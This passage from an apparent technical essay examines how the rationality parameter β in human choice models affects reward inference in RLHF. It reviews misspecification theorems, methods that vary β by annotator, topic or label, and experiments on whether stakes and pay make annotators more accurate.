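No choice model is perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes a small or a large error in the inferred values. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that either can happen. When people choose from a continuous range of actions, they can behave almost exactly as the model assumes and the learner can still infer values that are about as wrong as possible. But the proof changes people's behaviour only at the exact actions the learner observes, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

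Their more hopeful theorem sets a limit on the average error:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × model error

The model error measures how poorly the assumed model predicts people's choices. The constant c measures how sharply choice probabilities respond to the reward. It must be positive, which roughly requires that making an option more rewarding never makes people like it less.

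For large gaps, the limit is too loose to be useful. The household with a k of 0.5 picks the worse mortgage 4.1% of the time, while the assistant's model predicts 0.005%. These rates differ by only four percentage points, and the model error is 0.24. But at a gap of 10 the Boltzmann curve is almost flat, so c is at most 0.000045. Under the theorem, the inferred gap could then be wrong by about 100, ten times the gap itself. The actual error is 6.8, which is large enough to make the assistant take the bad deal.

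Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimated the role of chance or cared too little about the future in three small grids, and others who misjudged the controls of a spacecraft-landing game. They also recorded ten real players of the game, who tended to crash because they didn't allow for gravity. In each case, the error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the learner's model came closer to the person's behaviour. This is reassuring, but the learner had to infer only a single number each time, such as the position of the landing pad.

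Skalse and Abate reached a more pessimistic conclusion by allowing any reward function. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that a learner that misjudges how much people care about the future is not guaranteed to infer a nearly correct reward function, however small its mistake. In 2022 they had presumed that a small mistake of this kind would make the inferred reward function only slightly wrong. There is also no guarantee when the learner is mistaken about what people's actions lead to, though a wrong but constant β remains harmless.

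In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) also prove that under any continuous choice model, some small changes in behaviour can lead a learner to infer the wrong preferences. The proof relies on people who hardly care which outcome they get. If someone picks tea over coffee 50.1% of the time, a shift of 0.2 percentage points reverses their apparent preference. Skalse and Abate consider such weak preferences unlikely, but people may behave this way when the stakes are too low to be worth thinking about.

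The two groups disagree mainly because they assume different amounts of prior knowledge. Hong and colleagues specify everything about the reward in advance except one number, and their theorem assumes that the data would identify the true reward if the choice model were right. Skalse and Abate give their learner no prior information, and they acknowledge that some of their negative results can disappear when the learner chooses among fewer reward functions. A chatbot's reward model is probably closer to Skalse and Abate's case, because it is a large neural network that can represent a vast range of reward functions.

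## Should reward models let rationality depend on stakes?

If accuracy rises with stakes more slowly than a fixed β predicts, one remedy is to let the learner's β change with the stakes. Researchers have built reward learners whose β varies with the annotator, the topic or the individual label. Their work shows what information a learner needs to distinguish a change in noise from a change in reward.

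### Methods that already let β vary

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, made β depend on both the person and the question, since a doctor may judge medical answers well and legal ones badly. They simulated four teachers with different expertise, who compared short stretches of a simulated robot's behaviour. When the learner put each question to the teacher with the highest β instead of a random one, its final reward was 890 instead of 259 in a walking task, and 756 instead of 396 in a balancing task. The gain in the balancing task is less certain, because results varied widely over only five runs. The learner was also told which teacher had the highest β, and Daniels-Koch and Freedman accept that nobody has this information about real people.

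Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues (2024), in *Relatively Rational*, estimate β from the choices themselves when several people share the same values. Suppose two people judge the same pairs of options, and one picks the better option 73% of the time and the other 88%. Their log-odds of a correct choice are about 1 and 2. The difference in value between the options is the same for both people, so the second person's β must be about twice the first's. The size of either β can't be determined from the choices, only this ratio.

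To apply the same reasoning to stakes, a researcher needs people to judge the same options at two known levels. Comparing a phone contract with a mortgage doesn't work, because the gap between the options differs as well as the stakes.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let β vary by topic as well as by annotator. They sorted the annotators of a public dataset into 14 groups and its questions into 22 topics, and estimated β for each combination from 42,306 comparisons. To fix the unit of reward, they set β to 1 for every group on one topic, which also assumes that all groups judge that topic equally well. They can compare β across topics only because they assume that the same features of an answer have the same value in every topic. If a factual slip matters more in an answer about medicine than in one about films, the difference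 may appear as a higher β for medicine.

The same dataset describes its 1,500 annotators in detail. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) used these traits to predict β. People who were somewhat familiar with language models had a higher β than the comparison group, and people who were unsure whether they had used one had a lower β. The method assumes that an annotator's traits are unrelated to the questions and answers they see. That is reasonable for age or education, but stakes are a property of the question, so using them to predict β would break this assumption.

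Another approach sets β from the estimated difficulty of a question or from the annotator's clicks and time spent. None of these methods uses stakes as an input. Liu and colleagues' 2026 survey of RLHF covers β that varies by annotator or by topic, but describes no method that varies it with stakes.

### Lowering β for suspect labels

Tiffany Horter and colleagues, in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each label its own β. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability d that a cognitive bias influenced the label. The formula is

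β = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (t − d)))

where t is a threshold and a controls how sharply β falls around it. With the settings for their larger dataset, a = 30 and t = 0.4, a label with a d of 0.2 gets a β of 0.998, and one with a d of 0.6 gets 0.002. A label with a β that low has almost no effect on the reward model, so the formula works much like a filter.

Horter and colleagues tested it on two sets of multiple-choice questions about known biases, one with 205 questions and one with about 30,000. They reduced each question to a choice between the correct answer and an answer typical of the bias. They simulated the preference labels rather than collecting them from annotators, usually marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model. The table shows how often the language model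 answered correctly on the larger dataset after training. Before training, it did so 42.4% of the time.

| Biased labels per correct label | β fixed at 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

These improvements are large, but they depend on how well the judge recognises each type of bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, and by at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. The researchers also used 20 questions with known answers per type of bias to correct the judge where its scores pointed the wrong way. Real annotators' mistakes may be harder to recognise than textbook examples.

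The method works because it weights labels according to which answer the person chose, so the β in this formula doesn't describe how a person chooses. Suppose the correct answer is better by 2, and β is 1 if the person picks it and 0 if they pick the biased one. The Boltzmann formula then gives an 88% chance of picking the correct answer and a 50% chance of picking the biased one, which add up to 138% rather than 100%.

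A β that depended on stakes couldn't do this, because stakes are the same whichever answer the person picks. Horter and colleagues tried a version on the smaller dataset in which β depended only on how likely the question was to cause bias. The language model was then right 9.4% of the time, no better than with a fixed β. When β depended only on the answer, it was right 54.6% of the time. The test set had just 21 questions, all written to provoke a bias, so the likelihood of bias varied little between them. But the result is still what we'd expect, because lowering β equally for the right and wrong labels on a question leaves the wrong ones in the majority.

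### Reasons to let β depend on stakes

A fixed β assumes that k is 1 in every domain, but most measured values are far lower. A learner with an adjustable k can still set it to 1 where the evidence supports that.

The baseball umpires' calls suggest that people also focus more on important decisions. The effect is weak, but a learner given the size of the effect could interpret errors in those decisions correctly.

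The learner doesn't need an exact value of k. If it measures β on small decisions and assumes the wrong k, the gap it infers at stakes s is off by a factor of s^(true k − assumed k). In the earlier example, the household's mortgage options truly differed by 10, and the stakes were ten times those of a phone contract. The next table shows the gap the assistant would infer.

| Assumed k | True k = 0 | True k = 0.15 | True k = 0.5 | True k = 1 |
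|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fixed β) | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.15 | 7.1 | 10 | 22 | 71 |
| 0 | 10 | 14 | 32 | 100 |

If the true k is between 0 and 1, assuming 0.5 can make the inferred gap wrong by a factor of about 3 at most, compared with 10 for assuming 0 or 1. A developer might still choose a lower value, preferring an assistant that is too cautious because it overestimates large harms to one that is too bold because it underestimates them.

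### Reasons for caution

A designer could easily adjust β in the wrong direction by raising it for important decisions, on the grounds that people take more care when more is at stake. A fixed β already predicts that errors nearly vanish as payoffs grow, and raising it makes that prediction even more extreme. If the true k is 0.15 and the assistant doubles β for mortgages, it infers a gap of only 0.7 between the two mortgages. It would then accept the worse mortgage for certain to get the better phone contract, which it values at 1.

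Whether β should rise or fall with the stakes depends on what the reward measures. If it measures total benefit or harm, the reward gap between options grows with the stakes, and β should fall whenever k is below 1. If it measures how good an answer is for its question, like a mark out of ten, the gap stays the same as the stakes rise, and β should rise in proportion to s^k. With a k of 0.15, β would rise by about 40% when the stakes increase tenfold.

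Lowering β when stakes are high restores true gaps in value between answers, but it also magnifies false gaps caused by systematic bias. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the worse of two answers about a drug dose because it sounds more confident. With a β of 1, the learner assigns the worse answer a value 0.4 higher than the better one. Lowering β to 0.1 because the stakes are ten times higher increases that gap to 4. Participants in Nairobi kept choosing the same wrong answers to some problems when a month's income was at stake, so high stakes don't guarantee that the majority is right.

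A learner that can set a separate β for each level of stakes can also mistake real differences in reward for differences in noise. The choices depend only on the product of β and the reward gap between options, so the learner could shrink all the gaps for medical questions and raise β for those questions to match, without changing its predictions. The method in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) for estimating the reliability of online workers has the same limit.

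*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) takes this flexibility to its limit by giving every comparison its own reliability weight. A weight of 1 means the label matches the person's true preference, 0.5 means it is uninformative, and 0 means it is the opposite of the true preference. With as many weights as labels, the model could treat any label as an error. The method therefore assumes that most comparisons are reliable and penalises departures from this assumption. It would go wrong on questions that mislead most people.

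Finally, the learner needs to know the stakes, and it can't easily infer them from the choices. Suppose it uses the gap as the measure of stakes, so that with a k of 0.15 the log-odds of a correct choice equal the gap raised to the power 0.15. A gap of 10 then gives log-odds of 1.41. If sampling error makes the learner overestimate the log-odds by 10%, it infers a gap of about 19. With a k of 0, the choices contain no information about stakes.

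Developers would therefore have to supply the stakes, for example by asking doctors to rate how much harm a wrong answer could do. If k is close to 0, these ratings would largely determine how heavily the reward model weighs a wrong dose against a curt reply. It might be clearer to multiply the reward by the rated severity and say so, since both methods give the same result for a given k.

### The annotator's stakes and the patient's

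An annotator who picks the wrong answer about a drug dose is rarely harmed by the mistake, so how carefully they choose depends on other reasons to be accurate, such as pay, the risk of losing the job, pride or concern for strangers.

If annotators earn the same for every label and care about nothing else, they will be no more careful with a drug dose than with a film recommendation of equal difficulty. Their k with respect to the patient's stakes would then be 0, even if they responded strongly to their own pay. Most people care somewhat about strangers, so the true value is probably a little higher. But a k measured by paying people more for correct answers can't be applied directly to what a patient stands to lose.

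*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) attributes annotators' mistakes partly to lack of interest, fading attention and time limits. It also warns that different annotators can make the same mistake, in which case hiring more of them won't remove it.

Some projects pay for accuracy. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a scheme in which annotators of video clips earn a bonus for correct work and lose it if a reviewer has to fix their errors. Reviewers who check captions earn $15 for a set that is at least 90% accurate and up to $35 for a very inaccurate one, which gives them a reason to look for mistakes. These payments depend on how many errors there are, not on how much an error would harm someone who later relied on the data. A bonus also can't replace the six weeks to three months of paid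 training that new annotators need to reach 90% accuracy on tests.

### Does higher pay make annotators more accurate?

*Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) tested the effect of bonuses on an ordinary annotation task. Online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI system's verdict and could then change their answer. Some received a flat fee. Others could earn a bonus of up to $2 on half of the reviews, losing 80 cents per error, and up to $1 on the other half, losing 10 cents per error.

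Workers were right 48% of the time with a flat fee, 48% with a bonus when errors cost 80 cents, and 49% with a bonus when errors cost 10 cents. They did no better than guessing, so greater care could help only if they knew what to look for. The AI system's verdicts were no more useful, since the researchers had chosen reviews so that half of its verdicts were wrong. The larger bonus did make workers slightly more likely to accept correct advice after a wrong first answer, and Haduong and Smith initially concluded that pressure improves the use of AI advice.

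A further experiment in the current version of their paper doesn't support that conclusion. Workers who could lose a bonus spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the advice, but their overall accuracy barely changed. They also made slightly worse use of the advice, especially when it came with an AI-generated written explanation. A 30-second time limit clearly reduced accuracy. Haduong and Smith now report no consistent benefit from pressure.

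In another experiment, higher stakes made people more likely to follow wrong AI advice. Johnson (2025), in a different paper titled *Raising the Stakes*, asked 52 online participants to diagnose an invented disease in pictures of imaginary creatures, first alone and then with AI advice that was right in 28 of 40 cases. In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and participants expected a bonus of £1.50 if they were right at least 75% of the time. In the high-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening and the bonus was £4.50 for being right at least 90% of the time. With AI advice, the high-stakes group also took longer over each case than the low-stakes group but was no more accurate.

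This experiment changed the participant's pay, the accuracy target and the imaginary patient's danger all at once, so it can't show which mattered. Participants in both groups typically rated the importance of the diagnoses at 5, the top score, which suggests the story about the disease had little effect. With so few people, the study could also have missed a moderate change in accuracy.

AI suggestions can affect annotators' effort even when their pay stays the same. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. If annotators see such predictions while they work, their β may depend more on how confident the AI system is than on how much the answer matters.

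### How to estimate k from labels

The most direct design has different annotators judge the same comparisons at several randomly assigned bonus levels. The gap in quality between the two answers stays the same, so a difference in log-odds must come from the bonus. Each annotator should see a given comparison only once, so that they can't repeat an answer from memory.

Suppose annotators err 30% of the time with a bonus of 10 cents per correct label. If β is fixed (k = 1), they should err only about 0.02% of the time at $1, so a handful of errors among 100 labels would rule that out. Telling a k of 0.15 from a k of 0 is much harder, because the error rates at $1 would be 23% and 30%. A researcher would need about 660 independent labels at each bonus level for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more in practice, because labels from the same person are not independent. With enough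 labels per person, the researcher could also estimate k for each annotator and avoid the distortion from pooling people with different values of β.

This design measures how annotators respond to their own pay within the range of bonuses tested. To measure how they respond to someone else's stakes, an experimenter could hold annotators' pay fixed and donate either 10 cents or $10 to a charity for each correct label. The consequences would be real and of known size, unlike the danger to an imaginary patient, but losing a $10 donation is still a poor substitute for the harm that a wrong dose can do.

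Both versions need questions with known answers. Without them, the experimenter would have to pay for agreement with other annotators or with an expert, which rewards people for guessing what others will say. Known answers also let the experimenter detect bias by checking whether errors are concentrated on one wrong option. But they don't show how much better the right answer is, so the experimenter can't separate β from that gap when two questions differ in more than their stakes. One solution is to give people a reward function to apply, as Ghosal and colleagues did when they calibrated β, and then vary the bonus. That would measure β at each bonus level, at least for judgments in which people follow someone else's values. Annotators may still behave differently on open questions, especially if they recognise the test questions and take extra care with them.

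Repeated labels can measure noise when no correct answer exists. If someone picks the option they prefer with probability p each time, two independent labels on the same pair will agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 68% therefore implies a p of 80%. Comparing p at different stakes would show whether noise falls as stakes rise. But this method can't detect a consistent bias, and it underestimates noise if people remember their first answer.

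Agreement between different people also reflects their values. If annotators repeat their own choices 90% of the time but match one another only 70% of the time, noise alone can't explain the difference, and a learner that lowered β in response would be treating real disagreement as carelessness. Agreement also depends on how hard the cases are. In two sets of image labels, *Minority Reports* (2025) found that most images received few dissenting labels and a small number received many. A high-stakes topic with more of these hard cases would appear to have a lower β.

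Response times are easy to record and show whether people slow down when more is at stake. They are a poor measure of accuracy, as the extra time in Nairobi and in Haduong and Smith's experiment shows. They also don't reliably identify careless annotators. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators compared pairs of short stories, and their median time per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. Leaving out one unusually fast annotator changed the overall results by only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points. That annotator was a professional reader, so the speed may have reflected skill.

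*Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Liu, 2026) uses one set of comparisons to estimate both how much a person values different sums of money and how large their errors are, given what is already known about their attitude to risk. For choices about money, researchers could estimate k by extending this method so that the size of the errors can change with the stakes. The comparisons would have to mix small and large sums, because if people chose only between large sums, a person who cared little about the difference between $900 and $1,000 would look the same as one who cared a lot but chose carelessly.
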